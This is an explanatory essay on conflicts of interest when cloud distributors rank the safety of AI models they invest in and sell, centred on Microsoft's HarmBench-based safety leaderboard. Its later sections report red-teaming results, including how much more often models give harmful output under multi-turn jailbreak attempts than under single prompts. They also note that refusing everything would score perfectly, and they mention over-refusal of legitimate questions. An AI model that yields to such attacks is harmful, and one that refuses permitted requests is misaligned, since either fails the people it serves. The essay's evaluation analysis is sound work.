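# Conflicts of interest when AI distributors evaluate the models they profit from

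## How cloud companies own, sell and rank the same AI models

A business can buy access to an advanced AI model from its developer, the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It can also buy from a distributor, which sells access to models made by several developers. The main distributors are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, cloud companies that rent out computing power from their data centres and run other companies' models there. Each has a model marketplace, a catalogue where customers choose a model and pay for it through their existing cloud account. The marketplaces are Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

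These distributors also own shares in some of the developers whose models they sell, supply them with computing power and train competing models. Microsoft publishes a safety ranking of the models in its marketplace, based on a measure of how rarely they produce harmful output. It earns money when those models sell, and earns more from some than from others. Whether customers should trust the ranking depends in part on what Microsoft stands to gain, much of which can be quantified from 2026 company filings.

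### Conflict of interest and bias

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgment but gain from judging one way. For example, a surveyor who values a house for a bank while her brother is selling it has a conflict from the moment she accepts the job, though her valuation may still be exactly right. The valuation is biased only if it departs from what the evidence supports, in the direction of her interest.

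Share registers and contracts are enough to establish a conflict of interest. Establishing bias requires comparing the ranking with other measurements of the same models, or showing that the ranker chose methods that favored its interests, even unintentionally. Anyone who builds a safety test has to decide which harms to include and how to score borderline answers, and an interest can influence these decisions without anyone lying.

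The definition also requires a duty of impartiality, which a distributor might deny having. A supermarket has no duty to be neutral when it puts its own brand of coffee at eye level. A safety ranking is different because its publisher presents it as a finding about the models, and it is useful to customers only if they can read it that way.

### Who owns what

The fullest account of these ties comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the final prospectus showing that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when trading began. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had paid about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, which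 includes $10 billion for shares Google bought alongside the public offering. The percentages may since have fallen slightly, because the underwriting banks had used their option to buy a further 147 million shares by the time the sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), and new shares dilute existing holdings.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic exceeds its 14.6% stake because it also holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares. It can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the offering. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6% and add roughly $128 billion to the stake's value at the offer price.

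None of this gives either distributor control of Anthropic, because all their shares are Class N stock, which has no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of that class are primarily "strategic business partners", and the shares generally turn into ordinary voting stock when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The missing vote hardly affects the conflict of interest in ranking models, since a shareholder without a vote gains just as much from a higher share price. The distributors also record gains in their accounts well before any sale. Lichtenberg reports that between January and September 2026 Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its holdings in private companies, most of it from Anthropic.

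Microsoft's largest stake is in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026), a summary of a quarterly report that Microsoft filed in January 2026, puts the stake at about 27% early that year, counting all convertible claims as shares. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion in funding it had promised. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now unless it bought enough of them to keep pace.

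Amazon bought some of those new shares. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 27 February, Amazon committed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI stock at the end of March and a further $35 billion once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, an account of a Financial Times report by the investment site Insider Monkey. Alongside the share purchase, the two companies signed a contract for cloud services and an agreement to offer services built on OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon already supplied OpenAI with computing power under an earlier contract, so the deal made Amazon a shareholder in one of its large customers.

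Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, the main rival of its partner OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment for the quarter to June 2026, and the company bought more Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the November offering. Two of the three large distributors therefore own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fees, computing contracts and rival models

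When a customer buys a model through a marketplace, the distributor keeps part of the price. This channel has become very important to Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced a private funding round in May 2026, it described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. According to prospectus figures given by Lichtenberg, customers who bought through these marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The fees Anthropic pays these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

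According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount a customer pays as revenue and records the distributor's share as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer spent $100 on Claude through Bedrock and Amazon kept $10, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue. The 44% is therefore a share of what customers paid, and Anthropic keeps a somewhat smaller portion of that money than of the money from direct sales.

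The distributors also receive much larger sums through computing contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It must pay both amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has made promises on the same scale. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) reports that it plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Amazon announced that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement, partly to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

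A fixed commitment gives the supplier less reason to favour a developer than the size of the commitment suggests. Google is due its $121.3 billion regardless of how Claude ranks. Google still has an interest in Anthropic's sales, because Anthropic might be unable to pay if they collapsed. Google also gains if Anthropic grows enough to need more than the minimum capacity.

Microsoft's accounts show how much a distributor can depend on one developer. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own sales, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and that at the end of that year OpenAI had not yet paid $6.0 billion of Microsoft's bills. In the following quarter the revenue reached $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was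 more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. These totals combine payments for computing with the share of sales. Only the share of sales rises directly when a customer picks an OpenAI model, so the $10 billion overstates how much revenue a ranking could affect.

The distributors also compete with their suppliers. Google sells Gemini to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude, Amazon offers its Nova models, and Microsoft has its own models, including the small Phi series. A distributor keeps all the revenue from its own model, minus the cost of training and running it. When it sells another developer's model, it keeps a fee and whatever that developer pays it for computing.

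Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and it calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It adds that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms, and that they may give scarce computing capacity to competitors in which they have invested. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the passages list what could go wrong and are not evidence that anything has. These passages also concern harm to Anthropic and its shareholders. Anthropic has no reason to use the prospectus to warn about the related problem facing customers who choose a model by its safety rank.

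### What a better rank could be worth

A hypothetical example makes the stake and the fee easier to compare. Its inputs are invented, except for the 14.6% stake, which matches Amazon's holding in Anthropic.

Suppose a distributor's ranking leads customers to move $1 billion of yearly spending to one developer, and investors continue to value that developer at 15 times its yearly sales. The developer's value then rises by $15 billion, and a distributor that owns 14.6% of it gains about $2.2 billion on paper. If all the new sales pass through the distributor's marketplace and it keeps a 10% fee, it also earns $100 million a year.

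On these figures, it would take 22 years of fees to equal one rise in the value of the stake. That comparison overstates the stake's advantage, because the rise is a lump sum and the fees are a yearly income. If investors also valued the distributor's fee income at 15 times, the fees would add $1.5 billion to the distributor's own value, which is still less than the gain on the stake but much closer to it. The gain also depends on the assumed multiple. If investors valued the developer at 5 times its sales, the holder would gain about $730 million. A safety ranking might also move far less than the assumed $1 billion. If it moved $10 million, the gain and the fee would both be a hundredth of the size, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

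More importantly, a stake rewards the distributor for one developer's sales, wherever the customer buys. Fees give it a reason to prefer one model over another only if the rates differ or if the favoured model draws in customers who would have bought elsewhere. Otherwise they reward selling more of everything, because the distributor collects the same 10% whether the customer buys that model or a rival from its marketplace.

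### Holding shares in several rivals

Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and this weakens the motive to favour either one. If investors value the two developers at the same multiple, the sum is short:

*change in the value of the stakes = sales moved × multiple × (share held in the developer that gains − share held in the developer that loses)*

The table applies it to the same hypothetical $1 billion of yearly sales, at 15 times sales.

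| Share held in the developer that loses the sales | Share held in the developer that gains them | Change in the value of the distributor's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | +$2.19 billion |
| 5% | 14.6% | +$1.44 billion |
| 14.6% | 14.6% | none |
| 14.6% | 0% | −$2.19 billion |

The row with 5% and 14.6% roughly matches Amazon's position between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's OpenAI shares would offset about a third of its gain from steering a customer from OpenAI to Claude. Only equal stakes would remove the motive completely, and the distributors' stakes are far from equal. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it would gain about $4 billion for each $1 billion of sales that moved to OpenAI from a developer in which it held no stake. If the sales came from Anthropic, and Microsoft owned, say, 1% of Anthropic, the gain would shrink by only $150 million.

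Owning shares in several rival developers does not protect the developers outside that group. When a distributor invests in a second developer, it profits from one more company's success, but every developer it has not invested in remains in the position described in the top row of the table. A distributor with stakes in all the leading developers would have little reason to change their order in its ranking, but good reason to prefer that newcomers and independent developers rank lower. Some of this favouritism may go unnoticed, because customers who worry about it are likely to look at how the best-known developers rank against each other, where the distributor's motive is weakest.

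The distributor owns its own models outright. If investors also valued sales of those models at 15 times, moving $1 billion in sales to them from a developer in which the distributor holds 14.6% would be worth nearly $13 billion to the distributor. This assumption is generous, because investors seldom value a new product line inside a very large company that highly. But even at a third of that multiple, the gain would exceed anything in the table.

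A distributor also has a motive to make its whole catalogue look good. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist side by side within two or three years, with most companies using several of them. He thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, Amazon's main service for renting computing power, according to a report on an October investor call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). A distributor with that plan needs customers to feel comfortable buying AI models in general. If it published results in which every model gave dangerous answers to a third of harmful requests, some customers would put off buying anything, and it would lose both fees and share value. It therefore has a reason to pick tests that most models pass, or to leave the worst performers out of the table. An outsider who checked only the order of the models could miss that leniency,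 since an easy test can raise every score without changing who comes first. The outsider would have to compare the scores themselves with results from a harder test.

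## How Microsoft's safety leaderboard is made

Microsoft publishes its safety ranking, the safety leaderboard, in Foundry. Sarah Bird, its head of Responsible AI, announced the plan to the Financial Times in June 2025. Foundry already had a leaderboard that compared models by quality, cost and throughput (how fast a model produces output). Bird said a safety category would let customers "just directly shop and understand" what the models could do. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, a summary of the newspaper's report, the catalogue then held more than 1,900 models and the leaderboard would probably influence which ones customers bought.

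Microsoft launched the ranking on 20 June. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) says the ranking is meant to make safety "a first-class criterion" alongside the existing three, and recommends it especially for healthcare, education and finance. The launch also included a chart of quality against safety and five "scenario" tables that each rank models on a narrower test.

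Microsoft ranked models by HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gave separate tables to ToxiGen, its own test about implicit hate speech, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the Center for AI Safety's test of dangerous knowledge. Verdict (2025), summarising the same interview, had reported that Microsoft would base the safety score on ToxiGen and WMDP. The reporters may have had an incomplete list. If Microsoft did change its mind in those twelve days, the change probably affected the models' ranking, because the three tests measure different things.

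Microsoft presents the results as neutral. According to Verdict, the company positions itself as an "agnostic platform" for generative AI, and its training page for buyers, *Select models using benchmarks*, describes benchmark results as "objective, measurable data". Amazon and Google offer tools that let customers test models themselves, but neither is known to publish a comparable safety ranking.

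### Which models Microsoft tests

Microsoft's leaderboards cover only "a curated selection" of the text models on its *All AI models* page, which has listed as many as 11,251 models in total. To be included, a model must handle general tasks such as reasoning, answering questions and coding, which excludes specialised models and image generators. Microsoft gives priority to Azure Direct Models, which it sells itself under its own terms, and picks those it considers relevant to common uses. Azure Direct Models include OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own.

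Microsoft's *claude-opus-5*, a page in the catalogue, lists Anthropic's Claude models under partners and community, a group of models that the developers themselves typically validate. In a transparency note, a document meant to explain how one of its AI products works and where it falls short, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly against its Responsible AI standards. It says all others, including Anthropic's, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

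Read literally, that statement seems inconsistent with the leaderboard. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported on 30 June that Claude models held two of the top five places for quality. Microsoft probably ran those tests itself. Anthropic could have supplied the scores, since Microsoft includes developers' results on some model pages, but the quality score draws on 1,000-question samples of two larger benchmarks, and a developer would have little reason to publish results for those samples. The statement therefore probably means that Microsoft has benchmarked Claude but has not put it through the internal review that it applies to models it sells directly.

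The note also classes these models as "Non-Microsoft Products" under the customer's contract, so its wording may concern legal responsibility more than testing. Under the arrangement Microsoft announced in June 2026, Anthropic operates Claude on Azure's hardware and gives customers the service guarantee.

Outsiders cannot easily inspect the safety ranking. Microsoft lists a paid Azure subscription as a requirement for using the leaderboard, and its public guides don't list the ranked models or their scores. The full table has columns for both quality and safety, so the Claude models in the quality ranking probably have safety scores too. OpenAI's and Microsoft's own models have priority for testing and probably appear as well. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft Azure* comparison ranks Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra highest for general ability among the models on Azure, but a model can be sold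 there without having a safety score.

### From harmful prompts to a score

HarmBench consists of requests that a safe model should refuse. They fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Microsoft reports them in three groups, which it describes as standard harmful behaviours, including cybercrime and illegal activities; contextual harmful behaviours, including misinformation and harassment; and copyright violations.

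Microsoft's software downloads the prompts, sends them to a model and collects the answers. HarmBench's automated evaluator then judges whether each answer is harmful, and Microsoft calculates an attack success rate for each group:

*attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful prompts × 100%*

A model that gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 prompts has a rate of 12%, and lower is better. Liu wrote that Microsoft then combines the rates for the three groups into one figure, which it uses to rank the models by safety. Neither Liu's post nor the current documentation gives the weight assigned to each group.

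The measure's name is misleading, because nobody attacks the model. Microsoft sends the prompts directly, without any technique for getting round a refusal. Testers in the original HarmBench combined the requests with 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* record. Microsoft's version measures whether a model refuses when someone asks plainly for something harmful. That is useful to know about a customer-service chatbot, whose users are mostly not skilled attackers. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would resist someone determined to misuse it, even though Liu described a low score as robustness against attacks.

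Microsoft also turns off its guardrails, the filters it can run around a model, so the score measures the model alone. This is a sensible way to compare models, since shared filters would hide some of the differences between them. A customer who keeps the filters on should see fewer harmful answers than the score implies.

The WMDP and ToxiGen tables do not affect the main ranking. WMDP contains questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A high score is bad because it means the model knows more that could help someone cause harm. Leaving WMDP out of the main ranking probably helps the most capable models, which tend to know more about every subject. ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about 13 minority groups from harmless ones. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged statements that are hateful with the share of hateful statements that the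 model flags. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) points out that a model could detect hate speech well and still write it. Enkrypt AI sells AI security tools and promotes a rival leaderboard, but anyone can check this objection against Microsoft's description of the test.

### The limits Microsoft states

Microsoft admits in its documentation that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full safety of a system. It says that many benchmarks are saturated, meaning most models score so well that the test no longer separates them. Others are a poor match for the risk they are supposed to measure, or don't clearly define it. Microsoft warns that these problems can make a model look safer or less safe than it will be in use. Liu added that HarmBench covers a limited set of topics and can give "a high-level understanding of safety trends".

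Microsoft still labels the leaderboards a preview, which means it offers no service guarantee for them and does not recommend them for production workloads. It also tells customers to run their own safety evaluations, whichever model they choose. Microsoft promotes Claude in Foundry for agentic work, in which models use tools and act over many steps, but its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that evaluating models individually works less well for agentic systems.

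These warnings are accurate, but a customer can choose a model without reading them, because they appear mainly on the pages about method, while the top-ranked models appear on the catalogue's overview page. A buyer who sorts the models by safety and picks the first one is using the ranking to "directly shop", as Bird proposed.

### Seven choices that can change the order

Microsoft could report every number correctly and still favour a model, because ranking models requires at least seven choices.

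| Choice | What Microsoft discloses | How it could help a model |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Models that Azure sells directly take priority, and some models have no results | A model that would score badly stays out of the table |
| Benchmark | HarmBench alone decides the safety order | The model does well on HarmBench and badly on tests that Microsoft leaves out |
| Grouping | Three groups made from seven categories | A weak category shares a group with stronger ones |
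| Weights | None | The model's worst group counts for less |
| Guardrail settings | Off for HarmBench and ToxiGen, on for WMDP | The settings suit how that model's protections work |
| Timing of retests | "Periodically" | Microsoft retests the model soon after an improvement, while rivals keep old scores |
| Display | Charts of the top 10 | The model lands just inside the cut-off |

Choosing which models to include gives a tester the most power when it sees the results before deciding what to publish. It could then list a profitable model when it did well and omit it when it did badly, and customers would see only that a row was missing. Microsoft's published rules do not commit it to releasing every result. The priority for directly sold models exposes them to bad scores as well as good ones, so it is an advantage only if Microsoft also withholds some results.

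HarmBench rewards refusal because it contains only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that also scores answers to harmless requests for this reason, and Microsoft helped write the list of risks that accompanies it. Microsoft's own leaderboard partly fixes the problem by charting quality against safety, since a model that refused everything would score very poorly on quality. The chart is less likely to reveal a model that answers ordinary questions well but refuses a nurse's question about overdoses.

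Enkrypt AI objects that the different guardrail settings make the tables hard to compare. The effect is probably small, because the default guardrails block violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content and do not target the three subjects in WMDP. Filters that Microsoft does not control may matter more. Anthropic operates Claude itself, so switching off Microsoft's guardrails does not necessarily switch off any filters that Anthropic runs. A model's own settings can also have a large effect. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in multi-turn conversations. The attack success rate was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. Microsoft does not specify in its account of the safety test whether models run with reasoning on.

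Microsoft gives no schedule for retesting safety, though it tells customers to look for the evaluation date on each model's page. Two neighbouring scores could therefore come from tests run months apart. Microsoft is more precise about its speed tests, for which it sends requests to each model every hour for two weeks and refreshes the results regularly.

Most buyers look at the top of a list, so the way a leaderboard displays models matters. The expanded charts in Foundry show ten models for each measure. *Compare models using the model leaderboard (preview) (classic)*, Microsoft's guide to the older portal, describes a front page that shows only three. The fourth-place model may trail the third by only a couple of answers, but buyers who look only at the front page won't see it.

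### How weights alone can reverse two models

Suppose Microsoft tests two models on 400 prompts, the number of items in Stanford AIMS Lab's record of HarmBench. The results below and the split between the groups are invented.

| Group | Prompts | Harmful answers from model A | Harmful answers from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| Contextual | 100 | 12 (12%) | 6 (6%) |
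| Copyright | 100 | 4 (4%) | 4 (4%) |
| **Score if each group counts equally** | | **6.0%** | **5.3%** |
| **Score if each prompt counts equally** | | **5.0%** | **5.5%** |

Model B ranks as safer if Microsoft averages the scores of the three groups, and model A ranks as safer if Microsoft counts every prompt equally, even though the answers and verdicts are the same. The contextual and copyright groups each have half as many prompts as the standard group, so averaging by group makes each failure in them count twice as much as a standard one. This hurts model A, which is weak in the contextual group.

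Both methods are easy to defend. Weighting groups equally stops the largest group from dominating the score, while weighting prompts equally keeps copyright, which makes up a quarter of the test, from counting for a third of the score. A safety team might reject both and weight failures by severity if it considers help with a cyberattack worse than a page copied from a novel. Without published weights, a customer cannot tell which method produced the ranking.

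The evidence in this example is too weak to support either order. The 400 prompts are a sample of the harmful requests that a model might receive, and a different sample would give somewhat different rates. If *a* and *b* are the two models' failure rates and each model answers *n* prompts, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between them is:

*1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]*

If two models have rates of 5.0% and 5.5% on 400 prompts each, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, six times the 0.5-point gap. When each group counts equally, the margin is about 3.4 points and the gap is 0.7. Reliably separating rates of 5.0% and 5.5% would take roughly 15,000 prompts per model.

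This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because both models face the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt can be more sensitive, but that comparison does not support the ranking here either. Even if their failures overlapped as much as the table allows, B alone would have failed on eight prompts and A alone on six. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about four times in five.

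Enkrypt AI criticised Microsoft's leaderboard for showing no confidence intervals, the ranges that express this uncertainty. With them, Microsoft could show A and B as tied, and its choice of weights would no longer decide which appeared safer.

### How much the choice of test matters

Close scores are a problem with HarmBench. Stanford AIMS Lab marks the benchmark as saturated in a record that covers 81 models. The record's data come from direct prompts, as Microsoft's do, but a different automated judge scored the responses, so individual scores may not match Microsoft's. If most leading models fail only a few prompts, their rankings depend on a handful of answers, as in the example above.

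A harder test can reveal differences between models that look almost equal on an easier one. Conley and Chang compared 15 proprietary models in two formats. In the single-turn format, which HarmBench also uses, the tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. In the multi-turn format, the tester continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attempts across all the models.

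Microsoft has a much larger stake in OpenAI than in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how their models compare. With single prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 2.7%, a gap within sampling error. In longer conversations, Claude failed 11.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 24.7%, a gap too large to attribute to chance even if each conversation counts as only one observation. A single-prompt ranking would therefore miss Anthropic's clear lead in longer conversations. This isn't evidence that Microsoft chose that format to help OpenAI, because it adopted HarmBench before either model came out.

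Other models changed places. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in longer conversations, while that of Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.7 points. The highest and lowest rates in the study imply that Nova Lite failed at least 42% of the single prompts and at most about 30% of the multi-turn attempts, so Gemini was clearly safer on single prompts and Nova Lite in longer conversations.

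Cisco sells AI security products and gains when customers worry about attacks, and Conley and Chang warn that the order could change in a repeat run. Their single prompts also included manipulations that Microsoft's test leaves out, so the percentages are not estimates of HarmBench scores. But swings of 35 and 55 points are far larger than sampling error or anything the weights changed in the example. A distributor that saw both sets of results before choosing a format could put either Gemini or Nova Lite ahead while publishing only correct numbers.

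## Three views on who should rank models for safety

If a distributor can change the order of its safety ranking by choosing a different test, it matters who makes that choice and who can question it. Some people would let distributors rank the models they sell as long as they publish their methods and disclose what they own. Others would also have outsiders check the rankings. The strictest view is that a company that sells or owns AI models should not rate them.

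Microsoft's staff have written about this particular kind of ranking. Most of the other relevant arguments come from work on broader subjects, such as audits of algorithms or the power of online platforms, and need some adapting before they apply to a safety leaderboard.

### Letting distributors rank and disclose

Distributors already run the models, employ people who know how to test them and have buyers' attention when they choose a model. Most customers could not test a catalogue of thousands of models themselves. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told the Financial Times that safety leaderboards can help businesses "cut through the noise and narrow down options", according to PYMNTS. Liu wrote that Microsoft's version lets customers "move from ad hoc evaluation to principled model selection".

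Kozyrkov added that the hard part is weighing performance, cost and risk against each other. Microsoft's chart of quality against safety helps with part of this. A customer can use it to find the best-performing model that meets a minimum level of safety, or the safest model at the quality they need.

Liu also stressed that Microsoft uses "industry-standard public benchmarks", so outsiders can repeat much of the work. Anyone with access to the models can rerun HarmBench and publish any differences from Microsoft's results that are too large to be due to chance. This gives a distributor a good reason not to invent numbers.

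A determined outsider could probably even work out the weights that Microsoft leaves unpublished, because it ranks models separately on each of the three groups of prompts. Take the two invented models from the earlier example, and suppose Microsoft listed their overall scores as 5.0% for model A and 5.5% for model B. If each overall score is a weighted average of the model's failure rates on the standard, contextual and copyright prompts, and *x*, *y* and *z* are the weights of those groups, then:

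*2x + 12y + 4z = 5.0*

*6x + 6y + 4z = 5.5*

*x + y + z = 1*

The only solution is a weight of one half for the standard group and a quarter for each of the others, so Microsoft would be counting every prompt equally. Few customers would bother to do this, but one researcher could do it for all of them. But repeating the test can't reveal a model that Microsoft tested and left out, or why Microsoft preferred HarmBench to a harder benchmark.

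Some economists defend companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it. In *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) found in a mathematical model that banning this often hurts consumers, even if the company copies other sellers' products and steers shoppers towards its own. Rules against copying and steering generally did better than a ban. This is a reason not to ban distributors, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust their ratings. Shoppers can see a price before they pay it, whereas a business may use an AI model for a year without learning how it responds to dangerous requests.

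The remaining argument is that some information is better than none, and a biased ranking can indeed be useful. Suppose one of two models is safer, each is equally likely to be the safer one, and a test identifies it 80% of the time. The distributor favours one model, and when the other does better on the test, the distributor finds a reason to reverse the order 50% of the time. A buyer who follows the published ranking then picks the safer model 65% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest ranking and 50% for a coin toss.

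A buyer whose own tests would have been right 70% of the time does worse by relying on the ranking instead.

Buyers can make better use of a biased ranking if they know which model the distributor favours. In this example, when the favoured model comes first, it has a 60% chance of being safer. When the other model comes first, the chance is 80%, because the distributor had no motive to put it there. The best reason for disclosing interests is that buyers can then put more trust in results that go against them.

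Liu's post announcing the leaderboard explains the benchmark and its weaknesses but doesn't mention Microsoft's shares in OpenAI or its income from the models it ranks. Investors can find figures for both in company filings, but a customer comparing models is unlikely to look there.

### How people respond to disclosure

Disclosing a conflict of interest protects buyers only if they correct for the adviser's bias by the right amount and the adviser doesn't become more biased in response. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked volunteers, the estimators, to guess the value of jars of coins, and paid them more for closer guesses. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, but an adviser who had examined it closely suggested a value.

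Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was high. The experimenters told some estimators about this conflict and hid it from others.

| What the adviser earned money for | Advisers' average suggestion | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
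| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their guesses were $6.02 below the suggestions they received, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. But advisers also raised their suggestions by $4.00 when their conflict was disclosed, which more than offset the extra $2.67 that estimators subtracted. The average guess therefore rose by $1.33, which benefited the advisers. Disclosure also made the estimators' guesses less accurate.

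Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They suggested that others may have found exaggeration easier to justify because they felt that estimators who had been warned had only themselves to blame.

A safety leaderboard differs from this experiment because Microsoft's staff can't directly change a rival's attack success rate. The calculation is fixed once they have chosen the models, benchmark and weights. If disclosing the company's shares made them feel freer to favour a model, they could do so only through those choices. A distributor could largely prevent this by publishing its choices before it saw any results and then keeping to them.

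Failing to discount enough is a bigger worry with a ranking than it was with the coins. The estimators knew that the adviser wanted a high guess, so they could subtract dollars. A customer who learns that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI knows that Microsoft has an interest in ranking OpenAI's model highly, but has no obvious way to tell whether to move it down one place, five places or not at all. The customer would also have to allow for Microsoft's smaller stake in Anthropic and its full ownership of the Phi models.

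Later experiments found another problem with disclosure. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would gain if the other person chose it. When the advisers admitted this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would look like an accusation or deny the adviser a reward. The pressure eased when people could decide in private, could change their minds later, or heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser. This problem probably doesn't arise with a leaderboard, because a business choosing a model from a web page already decides in private and has no adviser to offend.

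Disclosure has helped in some conditions. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could pay to punish a biased adviser.

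These conditions apply unevenly to distributors. Microsoft won't sell its OpenAI shares just to avoid disclosing them on a leaderboard. It might well refuse smaller conflicts that would be embarrassing to disclose, such as a higher fee from a developer whose models it promotes. Customers can also punish a distributor for favouring a model by leaving, but they first have to find out. Estimates in the coin experiment could be checked against the coins in the jar, whereas a customer who follows a slightly slanted safety ranking may never learn how an honest one would have differed.

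### Letting distributors rank while outsiders check

If buyers can't correct for a distributor's interest, an auditor with more time and expertise could do it for them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) discusses how to design a "third party audit ecosystem" for governing AI. Applying this idea to rankings is attractive because the distributor would keep doing the expensive work of testing a large catalogue, while the auditor would concentrate on the few decisions that the distributor's interest could influence.

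In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) described more fully what such checks require. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 practitioners and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended laws requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards and to disclose the main findings. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditors and possibly accredit them. They warned that without agreed standards, a company's claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify.

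They distinguished among audits by a company's own staff, by contractors it hires, and by outsiders who have no contract with it. If Microsoft paid a consultancy to confirm that its leaderboard was fair, the consultancy would be a contractor with a reason to keep its client happy. An independent audit would need another source of money, or at least a contract that Microsoft could not end because it disliked the findings.

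Such an auditor should be able to see more than the published scores and what an outside researcher could learn by rerunning HarmBench. The most useful records would be the complete list of models the distributor tested, including those it never published, and dated notes showing when it settled on the benchmark and weights. With these, an auditor could check whether the distributor changed the rules after seeing the scores.

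Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, applied similar concerns to companies that rank AI models. One of their examples is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also publishes rankings of their models. While it was ranking models from OpenAI and Cohere, its website listed both developers as customers. Bansal and Maini didn't find that this had affected Scale AI's rankings. They suggested that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and adopt the information barriers that banks use between departments. They also called for separating the organisations that evaluate models from those involved in training them. Microsoft could not meet this condition because it develops models itself.

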